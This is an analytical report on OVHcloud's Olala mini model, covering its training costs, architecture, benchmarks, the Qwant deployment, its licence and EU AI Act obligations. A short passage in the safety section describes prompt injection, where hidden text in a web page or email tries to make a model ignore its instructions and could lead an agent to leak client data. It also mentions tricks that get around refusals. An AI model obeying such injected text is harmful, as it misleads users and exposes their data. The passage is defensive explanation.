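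Two published training runs show that 40% is optimistic. LINAGORA trained conventional test models with one billion parameters on Jean Zay, using about 555 H100-hours for 100 billion tokens, or 3.0 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per GPU. *DAARTH-7B-A1B*, by Yang, Luu and colleagues, describes a model much closer to Olala mini, a mixture of experts with Mamba and attention layers that has seven billion parameters, one billion of them active. They trained it on 73.4 billion tokens in just under six days with eight H100s. That is at most 1,152 GPU-hours, and only about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per GPU.

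| Source of the speed | Share of the H100's maximum | GPU-hours for ten trillion tokens | Cost at €2.50 an hour | Share of €7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed, well-tuned run | 40% | 42,000 | €104,000 | 1.5% |
| LINAGORA's test models | 30% | 55,500 | €139,000 | 2.0% |
| Yang and colleagues' model | 11% | 157,000 | €392,000 | 5.6% |

The last row is the best guide for Olala mini because small experts and Mamba layers use less of a GPU's capacity than the large multiplications in a conventional model. Olala's team had more experience with large machines, which would help, but it had to write or adapt software for an unusual kind of attention and spread the work over many more GPUs.

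Even a much longer pre-training run would not account for the full €7 million. At the slowest rate in the table, training on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did for Qwen3, would take 565,000 GPU-hours and cost €1.4 million, a fifth of the total. At that rate, €7 million would pay for pre-training on about 178 trillion tokens.

Jupiter could finish the 157,000 GPU-hour run in 13 days using 512 of its GH200 chips, about 2% of the machine. The presentation gives Jupiter's power use in a standard speed test as 17 megawatts, or 0.7 kilowatts per chip. At that level, the run would use about 110 megawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost some €17,000 at €0.15 per kilowatt-hour.

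### What else could €7 million have paid for?

At €2.50 an hour, €7 million buys 2.8 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the larger of the two EuroHPC awards on Leonardo. A team developing a new kind of model can use that time for many things besides the final training run.

**Experiments.** Developers test each design choice on small models before committing to a long training run. Debeugny told DirectIndustry that evaluation is the hardest part, and described repeated cycles of training, testing and retraining. One test the size of LINAGORA's costs about €1,400, so even 500 would cost only €690,000.

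The European Commission says Dragon-3B, an earlier model, has 3.6 billion parameters. All of them are active, so training on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 7.6 × 10²² operations, a quarter more than the estimate for Olala mini. Some of that training ran on Leonardo, which is not on OVHcloud's list, but the part on Jupiter could be included in the €7 million.

**Synthetic data.** Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, because it requires no backward pass. A model with 30 billion active parameters would perform 6 × 10²² operations to write one trillion tokens of training text, as many as Olala mini's whole pre-training took. Klaba credited synthetic data with cutting costs but did not say whether Olala's team had used any.

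**Failed runs.** Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes how the SmolLM3 team restarted a run after one trillion tokens and found that results from small experiments sometimes did not hold for a larger model. New designs are especially prone to such problems.

The table adds up the figures for one hypothetical programme. It uses Yang and colleagues' speed for Olala mini and LINAGORA's for Dragon-3B, and assumes 10¹⁴ operations per second for generating text.

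| Use | GPU-hours | Cost at €2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Olala mini, ten trillion tokens | 157,000 | €392,000 |
| 500 small experiments | 278,000 | €694,000 |
| Dragon-3B | 70,000 | €175,000 |
| One trillion tokens of synthetic text | 167,000 | €417,000 |
| One restart after a trillion tokens | 16,000 | €39,000 |
| **Total** | **687,000** | **€1.7 million** |

This is still only a quarter of €7 million. Larger experiments could account for part of the rest, and so could reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at every task. The other Olala models could account for more if any of them is larger than mini and had its own pre-training.

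The €7 million may also be the value of all the time that public bodies granted, including any the team did not use. Grants expire, and small teams often struggle to use a large one in time. The number of GPU-hours this sum represents depends on the hourly price, which OVHcloud did not announce. At €3.50, it would be exactly two million, the size of the Grand Challenge prize. That could easily be a coincidence, since the prize was for different machines.

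OVHcloud wrote that the public support brought the team together and led to its AI lab, which suggests that the figure covers the team's work over a longer period. The figure is plausible for such a programme, but it is much higher than the cost of retraining Olala mini with a finished recipe.

### Did the team use only European supercomputers?

OVHcloud wrote that Olala mini "was trained on three European public supercomputers", which does not rule out other machines. Rocking Robots reported that Dragon LLM trained the earlier model, Dragon, exclusively on Leonardo and Jupiter, without raising private money.

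Olala mini takes part of its design from Dragon-3B, so its development drew on at least four public supercomputers. The fourth, Leonardo, is in Bologna and also part of EuroHPC, which is consistent with the claim that the work was European.

The claim is well supported for pre-training. Klaba and OVHcloud both named Jupiter, and the European Commission and the presentation on Regione Emilia-Romagna's website confirm that the team had access to it. There is much less evidence about the later stages. Since April the team has belonged to OVHcloud, which rents out GPUs, and it could have done the instruction training on the company's own servers. Those servers could also be in Europe, but they are not public supercomputers. Using them would have been especially convenient for the version the team adapted for Qwant, a commercial customer.

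The training data is harder to trace. Developers often download collections that someone else has already filtered, or that another model wrote. LINAGORA trained its test models on FineWeb, web pages that Hugging Face cleaned, and Yang and colleagues used Nvidia's ClimbMix. If Olala's team used similar collections, some of the computing behind the model took place on other companies' machines, possibly outside Europe. The same applies to any synthetic text the team got from an online model instead of generating it on the supercomputers.

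## How well does Olala mini perform?

Olala mini works well enough to write short answers in a live search engine, but there is much less evidence about its general ability. OVHcloud announced the model without benchmark scores, as Goodtech's *OVHcloud lance Olala mini 7A1B* (2026) noted on launch day. Developers normally publish scores in the model card and technical report, so those are the first places to look. A developer's own scores still need outside confirmation, and other models of about the same size are a useful guide.

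### Is the architecture new?

At least three earlier open-weight models have roughly the same total and active size as Olala mini. The figures for them come from their developers.

| | OLMoE-1B-7B | Granite 4.0 H Tiny | LFM2-8B-A1B | Olala mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Ai2 | IBM | Liquid AI | OVHcloud |
| Release | September 2024 | October 2025 | October 2025 | November 2026 |
| Total parameters | 6.9 billion | 7 billion | 8.3 billion | 6.8 billion |
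| Active parameters | 1.3 billion | 1 billion | 1.5 billion | 1 billion |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 of 64 | 6 of 64 | 4 of 32 | 6 of 256 |
| Attention layers | 16 of 16 | 4 of 40 | 6 of 24 | 7 of 36 |
| Other layers | none | Mamba-2 | short convolutions | Mamba-3 |
| Context window (tokens) | 4,096 | 128,000 | 32,768 | 32,000 |

OLMoE is now mainly of historical interest. Ai2 reported in 2024 that the model beat Llama2-13B-Chat, a conventional model with ten times as many active parameters. LFM2 is a hybrid too, but most of its layers are short convolutions, which mix each token with its nearest neighbours and keep no long summary of the text.

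Olala mini has nearly the same overall design as IBM's Granite 4.0 H Tiny, which came out more than a year earlier, although OVHcloud says its model has "a novel architecture". Both models have the same total and active size, combine Mamba layers with a few attention layers, send each token through six chosen experts and a shared one, and represent each token with 1,536 numbers.

Olala mini uses Mamba-3 where Granite uses Mamba-2, and Differential-TPA where Granite uses grouped-query attention. It also has four times as many experts, which work on compressed lists. Other researchers had already published most of these ideas. Nvidia, for example, described this use of compression in December 2025 under the name LatentMoE. But the combination seems to be new.

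OVHcloud's team put recent components into an established design, as developers do for most language models. Making those parts train well together takes skill, but only a direct comparison would show whether Olala mini gives better answers than Granite.

### What would be a good score?

By a common rule of thumb, a mixture-of-experts model performs about as well as a conventional model whose size is the geometric mean of its total and active parameters. That is √(6.8 × 1.0) = 2.6 billion parameters for Olala mini and 3.5 billion for LFM2. Liquid AI likewise describes LFM2 as comparable to conventional models with three to four billion parameters.

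By this rule, if both had the same training, Olala mini should be slightly weaker than the team's own 3.6-billion-parameter Dragon-3B. But Olala mini was probably trained on about three times as much text, so it may well be better. It also uses less than a third of the arithmetic per token.

Liquid AI tested LFM2 in 2025 alongside Granite and the July 2025 version of Qwen3-4B, a conventional model. These are some of the results, as rounded percentages.

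| Test | Task | LFM2-8B-A1B | Granite 4.0 H Tiny | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine | 65 | 67 | 72 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions with up to ten options | 37 | 32 | 52 |
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | 78 | 81 | 86 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics problems | 74 | 58 | 86 |

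An MMLU score in the mid-60s would put Olala mini level with similar models from a year earlier. Qwen3-4B, a conventional model, does better on all four tests and needs about 8 GB of memory in BF16, compared with Olala mini's 13.6 GB, but it uses four times as many parameters per token. Users with little memory available and no need for speed might reasonably prefer it.

MATH-500 has only 500 problems, so chance can shift a score of 66% by about four points either way. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, the margin is less than one point.

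Test conditions can matter even more. IBM reports an MMLU-Pro score of 45 for Granite, 13 points higher than Liquid AI reports for the same model. IBM gave the model worked examples and let it write out its reasoning before answering, which probably explains much of the gap. Olala mini has four reasoning settings and comes in several file formats, so a score for it is informative only if the setting and format are both given. A laptop user running the 6 GB file with reasoning switched off could not infer much from a high score in BF16 with reasoning at its highest level.

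### Small models in late 2026

Small models have improved since those tests. On 2 December, Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026) gave MiniCPM5 a score of 11 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several evaluations. MiniCPM5 has 15 billion parameters and uses 2.77 billion per token. It comes from OpenBMB, a Chinese lab that Tsinghua University's language research group founded with the company ModelBest.

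Olala mini has one billion active parameters, which puts it in the group that MiniCPM5 leads. Artificial Analysis either had not tested Olala mini by then or had given it a score of 11 or lower. A lower score would not be surprising, since Olala mini is less than half MiniCPM5's total size.

Size is a poor guide when comparing models from different developers, though. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B scored only 6, although it uses about 11 times as many parameters per token as MiniCPM5. A larger mixture-of-experts model, K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B, scored 14. Training data and later training also matter a lot, so the rule of thumb above is only a starting point for estimating Olala mini's performance.

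Another of Artificial Analysis' tests, AA-Omniscience, rewards correct answers and penalises invented ones. MiniCPM5 scored −2, Qwen3.8 27B −6 and K2 Horizon −11, so even capable small models lose at least as much from invented answers as they gain from correct ones. Olala mini has fewer parameters in which to store facts than any of these three, so users should be wary of asking it factual questions without giving it a document that contains the answer.

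Olala mini is far less capable than the strongest models. According to LeMagIT, OVHcloud's lab wants to offer a European alternative to OpenAI and to Anthropic's Mythos, but Klaba thinks the most demanding work requires more than 1 trillion parameters, about 150 times as many as Olala mini has.

### The Qwant deployment

Qwant's flash answers are short, AI-written replies to search queries. A search engine normally produces them by finding relevant pages, putting extracts into a language model's prompt and asking for a brief answer. This suits a small model, because it only has to select and rephrase facts from the pages. A few thousand tokens of extracts also fit easily into Olala mini's context window.

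OVHcloud reported that Olala mini answers 20% faster than the model Qwant used before and costs a third as much to run. Debeugny gave Monde Numérique the same figures and added that quality had not changed. He also said that his team had specialised the model for Qwant, which the press release does not mention. The results therefore apply to a custom version, and a company that downloads the general model may not get the same quality.

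OVHcloud wrote that answers are 20% faster, while Debeugny said response time fell by 20%. The difference hardly matters, since an answer that used to take two seconds would take 1.67 seconds by the first description and 1.6 by the second.

The model is three times cheaper to run but only a little faster, which may be because a user also waits for the search, the retrieval of the extracts and the network. Suppose these take 1.5 of the two seconds and the model takes 0.5. A model five times as fast would cut the total to 1.6 seconds, which matches the 20% that Debeugny described. Qwant could also have used the extra speed to serve more people on each GPU, which lowers the cost but leaves each person waiting almost as long.

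The cost figure is plausible too. If cost were proportional to the amount of arithmetic, replacing a conventional three-billion-parameter model would cut the cost to a third. Replacing a larger conventional model would save more in theory, but small experts use a busy GPU inefficiently, so Qwant would lose part of that saving.

OVHcloud did not name the previous model, so it is hard to judge how impressive the saving is. Qwant introduced AI-written answers in spring 2024, according to cafetech's *Du renfort pour Qwant*. If Qwant had kept a large model from that period, almost any good small model from 2026 could have cut its costs. To show that the saving is due to Olala mini in particular, OVHcloud would have to specialise a competing model, such as Granite 4.0 H Tiny, on the same data and compare the two.

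The claim of equal quality is the weakest of the three, since Debeugny named no test or measure. Qwant could show people pairs of answers, without saying which model wrote them, and count how often they prefer each. With 400 pairs the margin of error is about five points, so the result could be even when people actually prefer the old model 55 to 45. Qwant would also need to check whether the cited pages support each statement, because readers often prefer a fluent answer even when part of it is wrong.

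Qwant is also a customer with ties to OVHcloud's founder, Klaba. In April 2023, Caisse des Dépôts (2023), a French public investment institution that already held a stake in Qwant, announced exclusive talks to bring the search engine into Klaba's venture Synfonium. Brandsit's *Założyciel OVHcloud chce przejąć Qwant „francuskiego Google* reported that Klaba owned 75% of Synfonium and Caisse des Dépôts the other 25%. It suggested the purchase could be a rescue, since Qwant had recently lost €9.1 million on sales of €11.9 million.

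Klaba's purchase of Qwant evidently went ahead, because cafetech later credited him with reviving the company, which had been close to insolvency. Unless the ownership has changed since, OVHcloud's founder controls both OVHcloud and its best-known customer for the model. Qwant therefore had a reason to adopt Olala mini besides its quality, so LeMagIT's judgement that the model has already proved useful there is weaker evidence than it would be if Qwant were unrelated to OVHcloud.

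The deployment is still evidence that the model can handle public traffic. Qwant has less than 0.3% of the European search market, according to cafetech, but a search engine receives unpredictable questions all day and must answer them quickly. Qwant would not keep a model that often crashed or produced nonsense for long.

### Is it really "agentic"?

OVHcloud calls Olala mini "agentic", and k33g_org reports, based on the model card, that it can call tools. An agent needs this ability to carry out a task in several steps. But being able to call tools doesn't mean that the model selects the right one, fills in the request correctly or detects when something has gone wrong.

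Developers often measure tool use with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which gives a model descriptions of tools and checks the requests it writes. OVHcloud's announcement contains no tool-use results for Olala mini. Any BFCL score for it can be compared with the score of about 58% that IBM reported for Granite 4.0 H Tiny on the third version of the test.

Reliability matters because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes finishes a ten-step task about 60% of the time. At 90% per step, that falls to about 35%. Checking each step with a program and having the model retry failed steps can improve these results, so small models work best on tasks where each step is easy to check.

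The context window also limits the number of steps. If the instructions and tool descriptions take 2,000 tokens and the final answer takes another 2,000, 28,000 remain for the steps. If each step adds 500 tokens for a request and some reasoning, plus a 3,000-token web page, the window is full after eight steps. The 128,000-token window planned for version 1.1 would hold 35.

Longer reasoning uses up the context window even faster. MiniCPM5 writes an average of 84,000 tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis, which is more than two and a half times what Olala mini's 32,000-token window can hold. Software can delete old reasoning between steps, but a model that needs to write that much would struggle with a window this small. Writing 84,000 tokens would also take 28 minutes at the CPU speed OVHcloud claims.

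Olala mini could plausibly look up a customer's record, extract a date and draft a reply, but there is little reason to expect it to work through a large programming project alone. Debeugny's stated goal is also modest. He told Monde Numérique that he wants to make generative and agentic AI available to companies without enormous infrastructure.

### What its makers recommend it for

The three uses that Debeugny suggested all have a short answer that someone can check.

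**Sorting documents.** The model reads a letter or form and picks a category, such as "complaint" or "change of address". The software can pass a document to a person when the model gives its chosen category a low probability. For example, if a bank receives 10,000 documents a day, its staff could sort the 1,000 least certain ones. If the model were right about 99% of the rest, 90 would be misfiled, which is acceptable for routine mail but perhaps not for legal notices.

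For identity checks, another program would probably have to turn the scan of a client's document into text first, because OVHcloud's announcement doesn't mention that Olala mini can read images. Olala mini could then recognise that the text comes from a passport and pick out the name and dates.

It should not decide whether the passport is valid. Ordinary software can do part of that job exactly, because the code at the bottom of a passport contains check digits. For example, a birth date of 27 July 1952 appears there as 520727. Multiplying its digits by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1 and adding the results gives 103, and the last digit of that sum, 3, is the check digit. A language model might get the sum wrong, and even a correct sum does not prove that the document is genuine.

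Much of a SWIFT payment message has a fixed format that a simple program can read without error. In the older style, for example, ":32A:261119EUR12500,00" means 12,500 euros on 19 November 2026. A language model is more useful for free text, such as a note in which another bank reports sending a payment twice and asks for one back. Olala mini could label the note as a refund request and extract the payment's reference number for an employee to confirm.

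A company can test any of these uses fairly cheaply. It needs a few hundred of its own documents with known answers, kept out of the training data. If the model gets 97% of 500 documents right, the margin of error is about 1.5 points. Running Granite 4.0 H Tiny and a small Qwen model on the same documents would be more informative than a general benchmark and would show whether specialisation is worth paying for.

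### Safety and outside tests

OVHcloud's announcement reports no safety test results, though the model card or technical report could contain some. Useful tests would measure how often the model helps with harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and whether people can talk it out of its refusals. Artificial Analysis covers all three in its Safety Index, which combines four public evaluations with its own test using common tricks to get around refusals.

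Such scores would apply only to the version tested. OVHcloud also promised to release the base model, which normally has no training in refusing requests, and anyone can train the published weights further to remove refusals. Training the model for a specialised task can also weaken refusals by accident, so a company that adapts Olala mini should repeat the tests on its own version. The model's small size limits the potential damage somewhat, because it is less able to help with crimes that involve difficult tasks.

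Businesses are more likely to run into misleading input, such as a web page or customer email containing hidden text meant to make the model ignore its instructions. This is called prompt injection. It might put false information in a search answer, but it could make an agent with access to email leak a client's data. The safest setup requires a person's approval before the model can use a tool to do anything seriously harmful.

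k33g_org's CPU trial is one of the few detailed user reports from the days after the launch. The sample request asked for an explanation of Dungeons & Dragons, and the trial did not measure accuracy, so it is weak evidence about the quality of Olala mini's answers.

Having to use a special version of llama.cpp probably discourages other testers. Many hobbyists try a new model within hours if it works in Ollama or LM Studio, and their complaints reveal faults such as endless repetition or poor French. French deserves particular attention because Qwant and many of OVHcloud's customers need it, and the model's tokenizer seems to come from Qwen. A simple first test would be to ask the same 500 questions in French and English, with reasoning off and on, and compare the four scores.

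## How open is Olala, and what does EU law require?

Olala mini is an open-weight model. Anyone may download it, change it and sell the result, but OVHcloud has not promised to publish the data or code that produced it. EU law normally gives the developer of a general-purpose model four duties, and removes two of them if the model is open. The other two, to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training data, probably apply to Olala mini, although its training may have used too little computation to meet the European Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model.

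### What OVHcloud publishes

Neither OVHcloud's list of released items nor Goodtech's includes the training data, the training code or any checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Goodtech still described the release of the final weights, base model, technical report and AI Act documents as complete openness.

The technical report could still link to some of these. OVHai LLM has also published its modified copy of llama.cpp, but that code only runs the finished model. According to a presentation from the consultancy inno3 (2026), the French model Lucie 7B went further by making its data, code, and intermediate and final weights public.

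Outsiders could use the training data to check whether Olala mini was trained on benchmark questions or pirated books, and the code to repeat the training. Checkpoints are useful to anyone who wants to continue the training. Developers usually make smaller and smaller changes to the parameters towards the end of pre-training, and making large changes again afterwards can erase some of what the model learned. Starting from a checkpoint saved before that final phase avoids this problem.

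### What the Apache 2.0 licence allows

Apache 2.0 is a common software licence. It lets anyone use, copy, change and distribute the model for any purpose, including a commercial one, without paying. It also covers any patents of OVHcloud's that using the model would otherwise infringe, though a user who sues over patents in the model loses that protection. Someone who passes the model on has to:

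- include a copy of the licence
- mark the files they changed
- keep the existing copyright and attribution notices

People who modify Olala mini don't have to publish their changes. A bank can train it on its records and keep the result private, or sell it under different terms. OVHcloud cannot withdraw the licence from people who comply with it, so they could keep using Olala mini even if the company released version 2.0 on stricter terms.

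The licence gives no warranty and no right to use OVHcloud's trademarks. It covers only rights that OVHcloud can grant. If an author objects to the use of a book in training, the Apache licence doesn't settle the dispute.

Debeugny told Monde Numérique that he hopes other developers will fine-tune the models and form a community whose feedback improves them. Developers can start from either Olala mini or its base model. Olala mini already follows instructions, so it needs fewer examples to learn a narrow task such as sorting letters. But it comes with OVHcloud's choices about style, refusals and reasoning, and training it much further on plain text can damage its ability to follow instructions.

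The base model is the better choice for someone with a lot of text. A legal publisher with two billion tokens of court rulings could continue pre-training the model on them, then add its own instruction training. At the speed Yang and colleagues achieved with their similar model, the pre-training would take about 30 GPU-hours and cost less than €80, probably far less than writing good instruction examples.

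### Open source or open weight?

OVHcloud calls Olala mini "open source" and Debeugny calls it "open weight". The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the American non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. The table compares that definition's main requirements with what OVHcloud has announced.

| OSI requirement | Olala mini | Met? |
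|---|---|---|
| Freedom to use, change and share the system for any purpose | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Parameters under open terms | Final weights and base model | Yes, if the base model has the same licence |
| Code for preparing the data, training the model and running it | Code for running it | No sign of the rest |
| Detailed information about the training data | Possibly some in the technical report | Doubtful |

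OSI requires developers to describe all of their training data, including how they selected and filtered it, and to list where others can get the parts that are available. The description must be good enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers don't have to publish the data itself, since they often have no right to republish it, and checkpoints are optional. OVHcloud could therefore meet the definition without releasing any training text, but it would have to publish the training code and an unusually thorough technical report.

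Supporters of this stricter usage compare a model's weights to a program published without its source code. Programmers write source code, and a computer translates it into a program that is very hard for people to read. Publishing only the program doesn't make it open source. Similarly, users who have only the weights can run the model, but they can't trace a strange answer to the text that caused it, or remove a bad source and train the model again. If releasing the weights is enough to call a model open source, developers who publish everything also lose a simple way to set themselves apart.

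The comparison with a compiled program is limited because developers routinely modify published weights, while programmers rarely edit compiled programs. Few developers would retrain Olala mini from scratch, at a cost of perhaps €392,000, when fine-tuning costs much less, so the weights are the useful part for most users.

EU law also uses the looser definition. According to the AI Act's text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, an open model needs a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution. The developer must also publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. The article does not make publishing the training code or data a condition.

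"Open source" is a fair description of Olala mini's licence, but "open weight" describes the release as a whole better because it doesn't lead buyers to expect the data and code. The European Open Source AI Index assesses items such as data, weights, training code and documentation separately instead of choosing a single label. Its last update was on 27 August, before Olala came out.

### What the AI Act requires

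The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover models that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Article 53 gives the providers of these models four main duties.

| Duty | Who benefits | For open models |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation | Authorities that request it | Lifted |
| Information on what the model can and cannot do | Companies that build it into their products | Lifted |
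| A policy for complying with copyright law | Authors and other rights holders | Still applies |
| A public summary of the training content | Everyone, especially rights holders | Still applies |

According to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, lawmakers kept the requirements for a copyright policy and a training-data summary because an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright.

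EU copyright law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has opted out. Owners can opt out by putting an instruction on a website that crawlers (programs that collect web pages) can read. The copyright policy must therefore include a way to detect and obey these instructions. If OVHai LLM downloaded ready-made collections of web pages, it also depended on how carefully their creators had followed the instructions.

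According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models, the exemptions also require a licence that allows use of the model "without monetisation". OVHcloud plans to charge for hosting and specialising Olala, but the model probably still qualifies because anyone can download and use the weights for free. If the Commission disagreed, OVHcloud would also have to provide the technical documentation and the information for other companies. The promised technical report could cover part of both.

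The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Olala mini is too recent to qualify for this extension. The Act caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OVHcloud's latest annual revenue, the maximum would be about €34 million.

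According to the Commission's FAQ, a provider can place a model on the market by having it built into an application, so the provider's duties can start before the model is available for download. OVHcloud's duties for Olala mini may therefore have begun when Qwant first used the model to answer the public's questions, some time before the launch.

### Does Olala mini fall under these duties?

The law has no exact test for a general-purpose model, so the Commission proposed a rough one in its guidelines. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

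Olala mini generates language, so the result depends on its training. By the rule of six operations per active parameter and token, a model with one billion active parameters reaches the threshold at

10²³ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 16.7 trillion tokens.

OVHcloud did not announce how many tokens it trained Olala mini on, but at a plausible ten trillion, the model would reach 60% of the threshold. The table compares this with other cases.

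| Model | Training tokens | Operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olala mini, if trained on ten trillion | 10 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 60% |
| Olala mini, if trained on as much as Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 216% |
| Dragon-3B | 3.5 trillion | 7.6 × 10²² | 76% |
| SmolLM3 | 11 trillion | 2.0 × 10²³ | 198% |
| A conventional model with 6.8 billion parameters | 10 trillion | 4.1 × 10²³ | 408% |

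Without its mixture-of-experts design, Olala mini would be far above the threshold. The Commission had considered a much lower threshold of 10²² operations, according to a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick (*EU Commission*, 2025). Olala mini would have exceeded that threshold after training on 1.7 trillion tokens.

Generating synthetic data could also push Olala mini over the threshold. For the most powerful models, the Act counts this work as part of training computation. If the Commission did the same at the lower threshold, and the team had a model with 30 billion active parameters write one trillion tokens, that would add another 6 × 10²² operations. Together with pre-training on ten trillion tokens, this would bring Olala mini to 120% of the threshold.

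Even a total below 10²³ would not exempt the model, because the Commission's FAQ describes that number as an indication. A smaller model still counts if it is general enough and performs a wide range of tasks competently. Olala mini answers questions, writes some code and can call tools, and OVHcloud has adapted the family for translation and summarising. These tasks cover a wide range, but the lack of benchmark scores makes it harder to judge how competently the model performs them.

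The duties therefore probably apply to Olala mini. OVHcloud promised compliance documents at the launch, which suggests that it agrees or at least prefers not to take the risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

Companies that adapt Olala mini face much lighter requirements. Under the guidelines, they become providers only if their changes use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, that means training on about 3.3 trillion more. The legal publisher with two billion tokens would use one five-thousandth of the original computation. A company that exceeded the threshold would only have to document its own changes and the new training data.

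### What changes with the larger models?

Training version 2.0 will almost certainly take more than 10²³ operations. ICTjournal gave its minimum size as 100 billion parameters. Even at that size, with only 4% of the parameters active, training on ten trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²³ operations.

The Act has stricter rules for models that pose a "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose one. Developers of such models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from any of the Act's requirements if the model poses a systemic risk.

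Version 2.0 should stay well below 10²⁵ operations. With 300 billion parameters, the top of Klaba's range, and the same 4% active share and ten trillion training tokens, it would need 7.2 × 10²³. Klaba eventually wants to train a model with 3,000 billion parameters. With 4% of them active, or 120 billion, it would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 14 trillion tokens. OVHcloud could still publish the weights, but it would first have to assess the risks, including those from the offensive cybersecurity abilities it wants its models to have.

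### What should the compliance documents contain?

Neither OVHcloud's announcement nor the press coverage describes what the company's AI Act documents contain. If the Act applies to Olala mini as an open model, OVHcloud has to publish only the summary of training content, not its copyright policy.

The summary follows a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Methodology*, split the template into 242 points to grade completed summaries. The template's main sections cover public datasets, private datasets, pages the developer collected from the web, data from users, synthetic data, and the processing of all this material. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template, developers must list all the large public datasets they used. This would answer most of the open questions about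 where Olala mini's text came from.

OVHcloud's summary might not give the number of tokens, because the template has only broad size bands. For example, the Swiss National AI Institute (2026) ticked the top band, for more than ten trillion tokens, in its summary for the Apertus 1.5 models. If OVHcloud ticked the band below, for one billion to ten trillion, Olala mini's pre-training would have been under the 10²³ threshold. A tick in the top band wouldn't show whether it was under the threshold, since the model could have been trained on 11 trillion tokens or 20 trillion.

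The full technical documentation would be more useful on this point, because it has to include the computing resources and energy used in training. Developers of open models don't have to prepare it, but OVHcloud may have done so anyway.

A published summary may not be informative. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin looks for these summaries and grades them. In its August blog post *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most earned about a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Many developers said they had used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but not which edition. None named the individual websites they had collected pages from, although the template has a field for this.

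By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none that AIAL could find. Among the 46 was IBM's Granite 4.0 H, the family that includes Olala mini's closest relative. Olala mini itself was on neither list, but OVHcloud may still have published a summary, since summaries are often hard to find and AIAL may not have checked such a new model.

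A small developer can write a better summary, as Hugging Face did for SmolLM3. It trained the model only on public datasets, and AIAL gave the summary a B+ for both transparency and usefulness. Such a summary is fairly easy to write because anyone can look up the datasets. It would be harder for OVHcloud if Olala's training text included private documents or pages the team had collected itself, but the summary would also matter more, because outsiders couldn't learn about that text any other way.

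## Does Olala make Europe less dependent on foreign AI?

Olala mini makes Europe slightly less dependent on foreign AI. Anyone who has downloaded it can keep using it whatever a foreign supplier or government decides. But it suits only fairly simple tasks, it needs foreign chips, and several earlier European models offer the same independence.

### The argument for it

Klaba told AFP that Europe lacks large-scale AI companies and that OVHcloud can play a role because it already has the cloud infrastructure, The Brussels Times reported. In its press release, OVHcloud said Olala mini demonstrates that European companies can train agentic models from scratch.

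Debeugny cares more about the number of suppliers. He told Monde Numérique that Europe needs "ten Mistrals", because depending on one supplier is a weakness even if that supplier is European. He said that for a company, sovereignty means strategic autonomy.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the American lab Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers lost access to them until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Klaba announced his plans for frontier models five days after the order.

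A simple calculation shows how far Debeugny's remedy goes. Suppose each European supplier has a 20% chance of failing its customers over the next few years, for example because a foreign company buys it. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of something that stops all of them at once, such as a halt in chip deliveries. The risk of having no supplier left is then 24% with one supplier, 8.8% with two, 5.8% with three and 5.0% with ten. A second supplier helps a great deal. After the third, almost all the remaining risk comes from what the suppliers have in common. (More suppliers could still keep prices down.)

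### Chips and computing sites

Olala still depends on foreign chips. All the GPUs that OVHcloud listed for Olala mini's training come from Nvidia, an American company that has them made mostly in Taiwan. The US government has already come close to limiting Europe's supply. In January 2025 it published a rule that would have capped sales of AI chips to many countries, including Luxembourg, where the MeluXina supercomputer is located. It dropped the rule that May, shortly before companies would have had to comply.

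Chips that are already installed would keep working after a ban on new deliveries, and Olala mini needs few of them. Pre-training probably took about two weeks on a small part of Jupiter, and the finished model runs on ordinary processors. Most of those are also American designs, but European offices already have millions of them, so a ban would take years to matter. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters would not have this advantage.

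OVHcloud is trying to rely less on Nvidia, but it is still turning to an American supplier. It has chosen hardware from SambaNova, a chip designer based in California, for AI Endpoints, the service through which customers use models on OVHcloud's servers.

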